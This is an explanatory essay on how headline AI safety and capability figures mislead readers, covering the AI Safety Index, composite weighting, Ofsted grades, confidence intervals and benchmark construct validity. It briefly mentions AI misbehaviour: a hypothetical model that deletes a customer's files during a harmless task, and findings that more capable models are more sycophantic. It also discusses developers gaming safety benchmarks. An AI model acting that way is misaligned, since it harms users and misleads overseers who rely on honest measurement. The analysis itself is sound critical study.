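# What goes wrong when AI safety and capability are published as headline numbers

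## What headline metrics are and why they are published

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3. A hospital choosing AI software could treat the grade as a reason to prefer Claude. An investor could treat it as a sign of lower legal risk, and a legislator could call for regulation on the grounds that no company reached a B. Few of these people will read the hundred-plus pages of evidence behind the grade, so most will act on the letter and the rank alone.

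A headline metric is a single figure, grade or rank published so that people outside the measured organisation can act on it. The measured party is the organisation whose product or conduct the figure describes, such as an AI developer, a hospital or a school. The publisher releases the figure, and the reader acts on it or passes it on. One party can hold two of these roles. An AI developer that announces its own model's test results is both measured party and publisher, and a journalist who reads a figure and publishes another version of it is both reader and publisher.

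Headline metrics are much older than AI. British authorities have published hospital waiting times, police crime data and school examination results for years. *Unintended Behavioural Consequences of Publishing Performance Data*, by McGinnes and Muthu Elandy, describes the usual format, the league table, as a list of comparable providers ranked by some statistic. Most of what researchers know about how such figures go wrong comes from hospitals and schools.

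### Four kinds of AI figure

Capability scores describe how well a model performs tasks. Most of them rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models. Some combine many benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges 37 of them into one number, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

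A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory, number of attempts and budget during a test. A model allowed to run code and try each problem ten times will usually outscore the same model with one attempt and no tools, but a headline normally names only the model.

Chance also affects scores, because every test has a finite number of tasks. A confidence interval is a range showing how much an estimate could vary because the data are limited. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the conventional 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If another model solves 65, its interval runs from about 56% to 74%. A ranking would place the second model higher, but the intervals overlap so much that the data hardly support that order.

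Safety grades rate companies. Anthropic's C+, for example, summarises 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its readers, many of them business buyers, that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

Process figures describe how an organisation works. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Anthropic rated its work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI operates with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. The company drew the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, according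 to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders cannot reproduce them from public material.

There is still a good reason to want such figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and that they cannot show whether human oversight is keeping up.

Threshold statements place a model on one side of a line, for example "below the danger level". They often contain no number, but readers treat them as a pass or a fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "can help", and the difference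 is easy to lose in a headline. A threshold statement is also only as strong as the argument behind it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

### What publishers hope for

Publishers usually expect a figure either to help consumers choose the best performers or to embarrass low-ranked ones into improving. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy point out that official schemes often leave this mechanism unstated and assume that improvement will follow. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports that existing evaluations of health schemes of this design typically find little or no effect.

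The Future of Life Institute says it wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, creating reputational pressure that offsets the commercial reward for cutting corners. It also hopes to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments, an aim that has more to do with accountability than with consumer choice.

Accountability is also the main argument for publishing process figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that what outsiders know about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Without those releases, governments would have very little information about it.

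### From event to action

*The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) models performance measurement in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) as a loop. People measure part of an organisation, analyse the measurements and act on them, which changes the organisation and starts the loop again. When the people who act are outsiders, someone must first publish the results and the outsiders must read them. The full chain then runs from an event to recorded data, calculation, publication, reading and action. Each step can fail in its own way, and the safety grades illustrate most of these failures.

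**Event to recorded data.** Somebody has to record events such as a company testing a model or dissolving a safety team. The failure at this link is unchecked data, meaning records that are wrong, incomplete or controlled by the party being measured. The reviewers of the AI Safety Index relied largely on public material and a survey by the institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. For those four, reviewers may struggle to tell whether a practice is missing or just undisclosed.

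Calculating a headline metric from recorded data compresses many numbers into one. Reviewers each graded six domains, using weights of their own choosing, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the results. Anthropic's overall C+ doesn't show that it received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety (preparation against AI that could threaten humanity's survival). Readers also can't see whether the seven reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

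Once a result has been calculated, the publisher names it and decides whether to release it. If the name implies more than the calculation supports, the result is mislabelled. Releasing only the favourable results is selective reporting, which can mislead readers even when every published number is correct.

After an accurate figure is published, readers can misread it and intermediaries can alter it. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated agency story, listed the Chinese developer DeepSeek as fifth and its competitor Z.ai as eighth, but the institute's own table has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, copied the rank correctly but opened by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", a strong claim to base on a C+ for company practices. Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads"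 26% of its research under supervision, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude drives it.

In the last step of the chain, people act on the figure they have read. Buyers choose products and legislators write laws, and any earlier error carries into their decisions. The party being measured also reacts to the figure. It may improve the thing the metric stands for, or it may game the metric by finding an easier way to move it. Gaming happens at this last step but affects the first, because it changes the events that the next round of measurement will record.

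### Smith's eight unintended consequences

The classic list of such reactions comes from *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), by the University of York economist Peter Smith. It identifies eight consequences that publishers do not necessarily intend and that are likely to do harm, with examples from British public services. The definitions below follow a later briefing, *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* (Goddard and Smith, 2001). The AI cases are hypothetical.

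| Consequence | Meaning | An AI illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Staff concentrate on what the indicators cover and neglect important things that they leave out | A developer tests for the hazards that an index grades and skips the rest |
| Suboptimisation | Staff pursue narrow local objectives at the expense of the whole organisation | A training team raises its coding score with a method that makes the model harder for the safety team to monitor |
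| Myopia | Staff favour short-term issues over long-term ones that may show up in the measures only years later | A company pays for fixes that will count in the next half-yearly grade and postpones basic safety research |
| Measure fixation | Staff pursue success as measured rather than as intended | A developer trains a model to refuse the exact questions in a safety benchmark, and it still answers reworded versions |
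| Misrepresentation | Staff deliberately manipulate data, by anything from creative accounting to fraud | An engineer deletes failed runs from the log before anyone computes the score |
| Misinterpretation | Readers draw wrong conclusions because many influences on a measure are hard to account for | A buyer credits a model with a gain that came from a more generous harness |
| Gaming | Staff alter their behaviour to obtain a strategic advantage | A company delays an easy safety improvement so that next year's target stays low |
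| Ossification | A rigid system of measurement paralyses the organisation | A regulator keeps a test designed for chatbots, and developers go on preparing for it after their products have changed |

"Gaming" has a narrower meaning in this list than in ordinary usage. Smith used it for managers deliberately holding back performance. Goddard and colleagues trace the pattern to the Soviet Union, where planners judged factories on year-on-year improvement, so a good result one year meant a harder target the next. What most people now call gaming, raising a metric without improving the quality it is meant to measure, falls mainly under Smith's "measure fixation". Goddard and Smith give the example of a five-minute waiting target in NHS emergency departments, which some hospitals met by employing a "hello nurse" who made contact with each patient within five minutes and did little else.

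Smith's categories have held up reasonably well in health care. Goddard and colleagues held 41 interviews with managers, clinicians and officials in and around eight hospital trusts. Some described a "pending list", where patients waited to join the official waiting list and so were not counted. Others described reordering the codes for a patient's procedures so that an unwelcome one did not appear in the returns. One finance director admitted colluding with the local hospital trust to misrepresent its efficiency figures. Regional officials had picked the hospitals to span a wide range of performance, so the interviews are good evidence that these practices happen but not of how common they are. *Identifying unintended consequences of quality indicators* (Lester, Hannon and Campbell, 2011) later reported that British general practitioners described four of Smith's eight categories: measure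 fixation, tunnel vision, misinterpretation and gaming.

By 2001 Goddard and Smith had added complacency to the list, after managers told them that they could probably do better but preferred the middle of the range, where nobody would notice them. An AI company with a middling grade in a weak field has the same temptation. Goddard and Smith also found that fixing one problem can make another worse. Year-on-year targets, for instance, discourage complacency but give managers a reason to hold back.

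Smith still did not dispute that publishing performance data is desirable. He proposed remedies, such as involving staff at all levels in designing the indicators and keeping the whole scheme under constant review. He concluded that most indicator schemes will fail unless the people who run them seriously consider these deficiencies. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy cite him as expecting most schemes to fail, but leave out the condition.

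## Combining many measurements into one grade or rank

Smith's list covers how people react to a published figure. Other problems start earlier, when a publisher has many measurements and wants a single number. The usual solution is a composite index, which uses a rule to weight and combine the measurements into one score. The AI Safety Index is a composite, and so are some of the best-known rankings of AI models. Until 2024, school inspectors in England similarly reduced several judgements to one overall grade.

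### Building an index

A publisher has to choose the indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. Each step discards something.

A combined grade leaves out whatever its indicators don't measure, often because outsiders can't see it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its index cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), because they rarely disclose it. The choice of indicators also reflects values. One of the index's 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Readers who think such a ban is unwise would count an endorsement against the company.

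Rescaling scores before averaging them can change the order of the models or the gaps between them. Suppose model A scores 95 on refusing harmful requests and 60 on honesty, while model B scores 75 and 78. The simple averages are 77.5 for A and 76.5 for B. A common method rescales each indicator so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 100. If refusal scores among all the tested models run from 70 to 95, and honesty scores from 40 to 80, then A's scores become 100 and 50, and B's become 20 and 95. The averages are now 75 for A and 57.5 for B, so A's lead grows from 1 point to 17.5.

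Now the publisher adds a third model, with middling honesty and a refusal score of 20. This lengthens the refusal scale, so B's rescaled refusal score rises from 20 to 73 and B overtakes A by 84 to 75, even though neither model has changed. Stretching discards the original scores and keeps only each model's position among the models the publisher happened to test.

Weights can reverse the order too. Go back to the original scores and give refusal 40% of the weight and honesty 60%. A now gets 74 and B gets 76.8. To find where the order flips, call refusal's weight w and set the two totals equal:

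95w + 60(1 − w) = 75w + 78(1 − w)

This simplifies to 38w = 18, so w is about 0.47. A leads when refusal's weight is above 0.47, and B leads when it is below. No experiment could establish whether the right weight is 0.45 or 0.50, so the ranking depends on the publisher's preference. The publisher could at least state the range of weights over which the order holds, which takes one line of arithmetic for two models and a short simulation for twenty.

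### Compensation and minimum standards

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which statisticians call compensation. With equal weights, a model that loses ten points on honesty and gains ten on refusal keeps the same total. This is harder to accept in a safety grade than in a restaurant guide that averages food and service, because a user whom the model misled about a drug dose gets no benefit from its refusal to help someone else build a weapon.

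One partial remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalising lopsided results. For A it gives the square root of 95 × 60, or 75.5, and for B the square root of 75 × 78, or 76.5, so B leads even with equal weights. A stricter remedy is to require a minimum score in every domain. If the minimum is 70, A fails on honesty, however high its refusal score.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
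|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 77.5 | 76.5 | A |
| Average, 40% refusal and 60% honesty | 74.0 | 76.8 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 75.5 | 76.5 | B |
| Average after stretching the scales | 75.0 | 57.5 | A |
| The same, after a weak third model joins | 75.0 | 84.2 | B |
| At least 70 on both tests | Fails | Passes | B |

Minimum standards have drawbacks too. Somebody must decide where to draw the line, and a model that scores 69 gets the same result as one that scores 20. The risk of a wrong failure also grows with the number of domains. Suppose a company truly meets the standard in six domains, but each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it. The chance of at least one wrong failure is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A publisher can reduce that risk by retesting results close to the line, and can keep the detail by printing the domain scores beside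 the pass or fail.

### Ofsted's single-word judgements

Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, used to give each school one of four overall grades: "outstanding", "good", "requires improvement" or "inadequate". The government scrapped these grades on 2 September 2024. In the Department for Education's announcement, *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform*, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, called them "low information for parents and high stakes for schools". The stakes were high because an overall grade of "inadequate" could lead the government to transfer a school to new management, and two consecutive grades of "requires improvement" could also bring intervention.

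The decision followed the death of Ruth Perry, a headteacher. A coroner's inquest found that the inspection process had contributed to her death. Inspectors had graded her school "good" in most areas but "inadequate" overall because they judged that its safeguarding, the arrangements for protecting children from harm, was ineffective. Safeguarding was a minimum standard, and there are good reasons not to let strong teaching compensate for weak child protection. But parents could not tell from the single word which standard the school had missed or how the rest of it was doing.

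For the rest of that academic year, inspectors went on grading four areas without combining them into an overall grade. Schools Week's *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* found that 62% of schools in 1,218 inspections received the same grade in all four. An overall grade would have lost little information about those schools, but it would have hidden a difference at the other 38%. Quality of education and leadership received matching grades in 90% of cases. This may be because well-led schools teach better, or because an inspector who forms a good general impression of a school grades it higher in every area. If the second explanation is right, the four grades contain less information than they seem to.

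In November 2025 Ofsted replaced the old system with report cards, which have no overall judgement. Inspectors grade areas such as inclusion, achievement, and attendance and behaviour on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Grades now differ noticeably between areas. In Ofsted's *The ‘achievement’ grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances*, 30% of 921 schools fell below the expected standard for achievement, compared with 6% for personal development and wellbeing.

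The same difficulties recur on a smaller scale inside each area. Chantler-Hicks, in *Ofsted publishes first school report cards*, described a Hastings primary school where inspectors found that pupils behaved well but missed too much school. Because attendance and behaviour share a grade, the school got "needs attention" for both, and its head complained that this obscured the children's good behaviour. The grading rule within each area is also strict. Rigby, in *What we learned from four Ofsted report card inspections*, reported that schools in his academy trust met all but one requirement for "strong standard" and received "expected standard". He accepted that inspectors had followed the procedure, but thought the grade failed to reflect the schools' achievements.

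Other critics regret the loss of the overall judgement. In *Our game of guess the grade was more baffling than we hoped*, Lyons, a former inspector, puzzled over a school where pupils "thrive" and disadvantaged children get results well above the national average, yet curriculum and teaching are merely "expected". He argued that under the old system, inspectors had to explain how such findings fitted together. Scott pointed out in *First report cards show Ofsted still requires improvement* that a quick calculation from the area grades usually shows how a school did on balance. A publisher that declines to combine its measurements can't stop a newspaper or an estate agent from combining them, with weights that nobody has examined.

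Early evidence on the report cards is fairly favourable. IFF Research, a research agency, surveyed school, nursery and college leaders, and Ofsted released the results after about a year of the new inspections. 81% of the leaders agreed that their report card accurately described what it was like to learn there. Four in ten said inspection had harmed their own or their staff's wellbeing a fair amount or a lot, so dropping the single grade has not removed the pressure. The respondents were the people inspectors had judged, and their answers don't show whether parents choose schools any better with eight grades than with one.

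### Why ESG ratings disagree

Several agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, so comparing their ratings shows how far a composite score depends on who builds it. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six major agencies gave to the same companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies typically correlate above 0.9.

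They then traced the disagreement to differences in scope, measurement and weights. Scope is the set of attributes an agency covers, so two agencies differ in scope if only one of them considers lobbying. Measurement is how an agency assesses an attribute. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of labour-related court cases against the company. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

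Weights mattered more in the example of models A and B, where a small change in them reversed the order, because the two models were almost tied and both publishers used the same test scores. When agencies begin with different evidence, their choice of weights matters much less than what each of them counted. Berg and his co-authors also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it well in individual categories too. Ofsted's matching grades might have a similar cause.

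AI companies also have several raters. SaferAI, a non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities. Agreement between SaferAI and the AI Safety Index would be weaker confirmation than it appears, because the Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for the index's safety-frameworks domain and left only the scoring to its panel.

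### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, organised it into grading sheets and sent them to its seven experts, who included professors of computer science, a governance researcher and the founder of a youth advocacy group. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field against absolute standards, so every company could earn an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

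| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Averaging the domains gives each one a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. Existential safety therefore counts as much as information sharing, whose indicators include publishing the instructions built into a chatbot and completing the institute's own survey. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets much of its D+ for existential safety. If existential safety made up half of the total, Anthropic's score would fall to between 2.1 and 2.3, a C.

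Anthropic's first place depends much less on the choice of weights than its grade does. It leads in five of the six domains and OpenAI leads in the other, risk assessment, so nearly any set of weights would leave Anthropic on top. Readers can therefore rely on the ranking to see which of these companies the panel rated highest, but the D+ is more useful for judging whether the best company is good enough.

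If the institute had instead capped each company's overall grade at its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F, because all six failed existential safety. High grades in other domains could not have offset a low one, but Meta, which scored 1.32 overall, would have received the same grade as Mistral, which scored 0.33. Meta would also have had little reason to improve anything except existential safety.

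Converting scores to letters adds another distortion. The Future of Life Institute treats each letter's numerical value as a lower boundary, so a C+ begins at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition, in December 2025, to 2.28 in the new one, which put it below a C+, although the text of the 2026 report still calls the result a C+ in one place. Between the two editions, the institute also added two indicators and a new panel member, and either change could have produced a difference that small. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, which is also common, OpenAI would have kept its C+ and Anthropic would have earned a B-, making the statement "No company scored above a C+" false.

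The institute acknowledges many of the index's limitations. It says that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that grades are harder to keep consistent because experts choose their own weights for the indicators. It also warns that the index may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture, and that performance on safety benchmarks should be read as a floor because the benchmarks don't cover many real harms.

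Axios noted that several of the panel's members share significant concerns about advanced AI. Averaging their grades reduces the effect of one unusually harsh or generous reviewer, but it can't remove a view that most reviewers hold. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls. The objection has some force, because one indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once they have the weights. But open weights don't explain Mistral's lack of a published safety framework or its F for governance.

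The institute uses grades because it wanted a format that both specialists and general audiences could use. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, but the only hard evidence he offered was that more than half of them now answer it. The institute does print the domain grades directly below the overall grade and publish the evidence behind them.

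### Capability indices that change underneath the reader

Publishers of AI capability indices also have to replace a benchmark once the best models score close to 100% on it, because its scores no longer distinguish between those models.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a set of benchmarks itself and publishes a weighted average as its Intelligence Index. In January 2026 it released version 4.0, which sorted ten tests into four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. The new version dropped three older tests on which leading models were scoring close together near the top, and added harder ones. The highest score fell from about 73 to about 50, although no model had got worse. Anyone who compared December and January scores without checking the version number would have concluded that AI had become much less capable.

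Epoch AI had another problem to solve. Few models have taken all of the benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, so a plain average would favour models that had taken only the easy ones. Epoch instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, using a formula that educational testers developed for exam questions:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

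Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for a model at 150, 73% for a model at 160 and 27% for a model at 140. Epoch searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all its scores. A model that does well on a hard benchmark gets more credit than one with the same score on an easy benchmark. The two models can be compared even if they took none of the same tests, as long as other models' scores connect those tests.

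The formula only determines differences between models, so Epoch had to fix the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20.

With this method, a model's score can also change when nobody has retested it. Whenever Epoch adds a benchmark or a batch of results, it re-estimates everything. If a new result suggests that a benchmark is harder than it had seemed, the score of every model tested on it rises a little. The estimates should improve with more data, but a quoted score needs a date. Scores from different fits, such as Epoch's and the version Anthropic calculates for its models, aren't interchangeable.

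Both indices also let strength in one area offset weakness in another. Epoch's formula gives each model a single capability score, so a model that excels at mathematics but struggles with long computer tasks can score the same as one with the opposite profile. This may not matter much for following the general pace of progress, but it matters a great deal to a company choosing a model for a particular job.

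### Ranks finer than the data

Even a well-built index can produce a ranking that the data don't support. The standard treatment is Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's *League tables and their limitations* (1996), which examined British schools and American heart surgeons.

They used A-level results, from the exams that English pupils take at about 18, for 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges. Because schools admit pupils of different ability, they adjusted for each student's exam results at 16. The correlation between raw and adjusted school scores was only 0.59. They then drew an interval around the adjusted score of each school in a random sample of 75. For about two thirds of the pairs of schools in this sample, the intervals overlapped too much to tell which school was better. Changes over time were even harder to detect. In one local authority, where schools entered an average of 44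 students a year, no school's change from 1993 to 1994 could be told apart from any other's.

Uncertainty in a rate can make a rank based on it uncertain too. New York State published death rates after heart bypass operations for 87 named surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter looked at the first 17 surgeons listed. The surgeon in the middle of that group had lost 6 of 257 patients. The adjusted death rate for this surgeon was 2.79%, with a 95% interval from 1.02% to 6.07%, which contained the estimated rates of all the other 16.

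To put intervals around the surgeons' ranks, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter simulated thousands of sets of death rates consistent with the data. They ranked the surgeons in each set and recorded the range of places each one occupied. Only 5 of the 17 could be placed confidently in the top or bottom half. That number fell to 2 when the analysis also assumed that surgeons are broadly similar, which pulled extreme results towards the average. Other researchers had noticed that 46% of New York's surgeons switched halves of the table in a single year, and blamed the adjustment for patients' illness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought the switching came from ranking people whose performance is similar.

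The same process can create false success stories. A school or surgeon at the bottom of a league table has usually had some bad luck as well as a weak record. Bad luck tends not to recur, so many of them will rise the following year whatever they do, and the table's publisher may credit the table for the improvement.

AI benchmarks have the same problem with questions in place of patients. Suppose one model answers 82% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 80%. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be:

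√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.025

Multiplying the standard error of the difference by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 points. The 95% interval for the 2-point difference therefore runs from about −3 to +7, so the data are compatible with either model being better. Each model would have to answer roughly 3,000 questions for the interval around a 2-point difference to exclude zero.

Comparing the models question by question narrows the interval and takes less work, since both usually answer the same 500 questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Suppose the stronger model alone is right on 30 questions and the weaker model alone is right on 20. The gap is still 10 questions, or 2 points, but the interval shrinks to between about −1 and +5 points. If the models disagree on only 14 questions, split 12 to 2, the interval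 runs from about +0.5 to +3.5 points, and the stronger model's lead is probably real. The headline scores are 82% and 80% in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the publisher releases the results for each question or calculates the paired interval itself.

An interval also accounts only for the sources of variation included in its calculation. Artificial Analysis has estimated a 95% interval of less than ±1% for its Intelligence Index by running the same tests on some models more than ten times. This interval reflects how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not how much the scores would change with new questions of the same kind, which would matter to a buyer with different questions. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter dealt with the equivalent issue in schools by explicitly treating one year's students as a sample, because they wanted to draw conclusions about how a school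 would do with future students.

METR publishes error bars with its estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, but the Future of Life Institute publishes none with its grades. A rough calculation shows how easily its ranks could change. Suppose one of a domain's four reviewers raised a company's grade by one step, about 0.3. The domain score would rise by 0.075 and the overall score by 0.0125. Z.ai finished fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, so one such step could swap them. Closing Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI would take about thirty steps.

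Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that rankings can be used to pick out a few institutions at the extremes for closer study, but not to judge each one. In parts of its written findings, the institute sorts the companies into tiers, which its data support much better than a ranking from first to ninth.

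## Labels that claim more than the test measured

A score can be precise and correctly recorded but named after something the test didn't measure. Readers can see from a wide interval that a score might have come out differently, but an interval can't show them that the label is wrong. Suppose a model answers 91.3% of 10,000 school arithmetic questions correctly, and its developer announces that it scored 91.3% on "reasoning". The 95% interval extends only about half a point on either side, and an auditor who re-marks every answer finds no mistakes. Adding more arithmetic questions or repeating the audit wouldn't show that school arithmetic measures reasoning.

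Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its label names. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities they can't observe directly, such as personality, so they look for indirect evidence. The questions should cover every important part of the quality, and the scores should predict what people do outside the test. Scores should also agree more closely with other tests of the same quality than with tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this last condition to AI. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should agree.

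Bean, Kearns and colleagues found in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of those papers, 78% defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also missed benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, which are often the ones in the headlines.

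One of Bean and colleagues' examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger ones. Another is GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, which they consider a generally valid test of school mathematics but less clearly a test of "logical reasoning". Models also do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into their training data. Among other things, the review recommends that benchmark designers say what their definition leaves out, sample tasks representatively, test for leaks and study the errors to see whether models fail for the reason the label implies.

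### From a refusal rate to "safe"

Suppose a developer sends a model 500 harmful requests, the model refuses 490 of them, and the launch announcement calls it "98% safe". Going from that refusal count to "safe" takes several inferences. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks with such inferences in mind in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They recorded which risks each benchmark tests for, how it quantifies them and how its scores are connected to the real world.

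The number of refusals depends on what the scorer counts as one. Software that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" will record a refusal when a reply opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions.

The developer also has to assume that the 500 requests represent the ones users will send. A determined user can reword a request or spread it over ten messages, but 89% of the benchmarks in the review use a fixed set of test data, and 68% rely on single exchanges. The review also found that 81% look only for risks that researchers had already identified, with triggers chosen in advance. Yu and colleagues count this narrow coverage as the first of three core limitations.

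A review of 210 benchmarks found that they rarely measure risk as engineers understand it, which requires both the likelihood of a failure and its severity. Of these benchmarks, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels they use. On a test of 500 prompts, a 2% failure rate could mean ten replies that quote song lyrics without permission or ten that help someone make a nerve agent.

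To bring in likelihood, the review multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, which made up 0.05% of queries:

0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011

That is about one query in 90,000. The model refused 84.8% of sexual requests, a moderately worse rate, but the estimated exposure is over a hundred times higher because people send them far more often. The exact figure is uncertain because some values in the table seem to be swapped. The published results for sexual and violent content match the formula only if each uses the other's prevalence.

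The third limitation is that each score is a proxy for a proxy for harm. A toxicity score, for example, is usually a classifier's rating of a model's text. If the average falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily suffer half as much harm. Even a model that never produced a toxic sentence might delete a customer's files during an innocent task, and neither a toxicity score nor a refusal rate would detect that.

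Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. They ask benchmark designers to document blind spots, call a result an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability", justify severity scales, record exact model versions and draw test cases from real use. They also suggest treating a failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. This makes sense for dangers the test omits, but a test made up only of attempts to break a model will usually produce more failures than ordinary use.

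Their own demonstration also needs careful labelling. In simulated conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the "potential-harm burden" was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the calculation assigned 59% of users to its platform and 3% to Claude's. A public health official deciding where to intervene needs the burden figure, but a parent choosing a chatbot could easily mistake it for a comparison of how well the models respond.

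### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a team led by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary capability benchmarks did not. The team ran principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and the team used it to give each model a single capability score. They then correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks, with every safety scale set so that higher meant safer.

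| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

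The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so TruthfulQA behaved much like another capability test. A developer could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". But more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

They also found benchmark scores labelled in a way the benchmark's designers hadn't intended. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and includes questions whose context settles the answer as a comparison. Scores on the comparison questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety metric.

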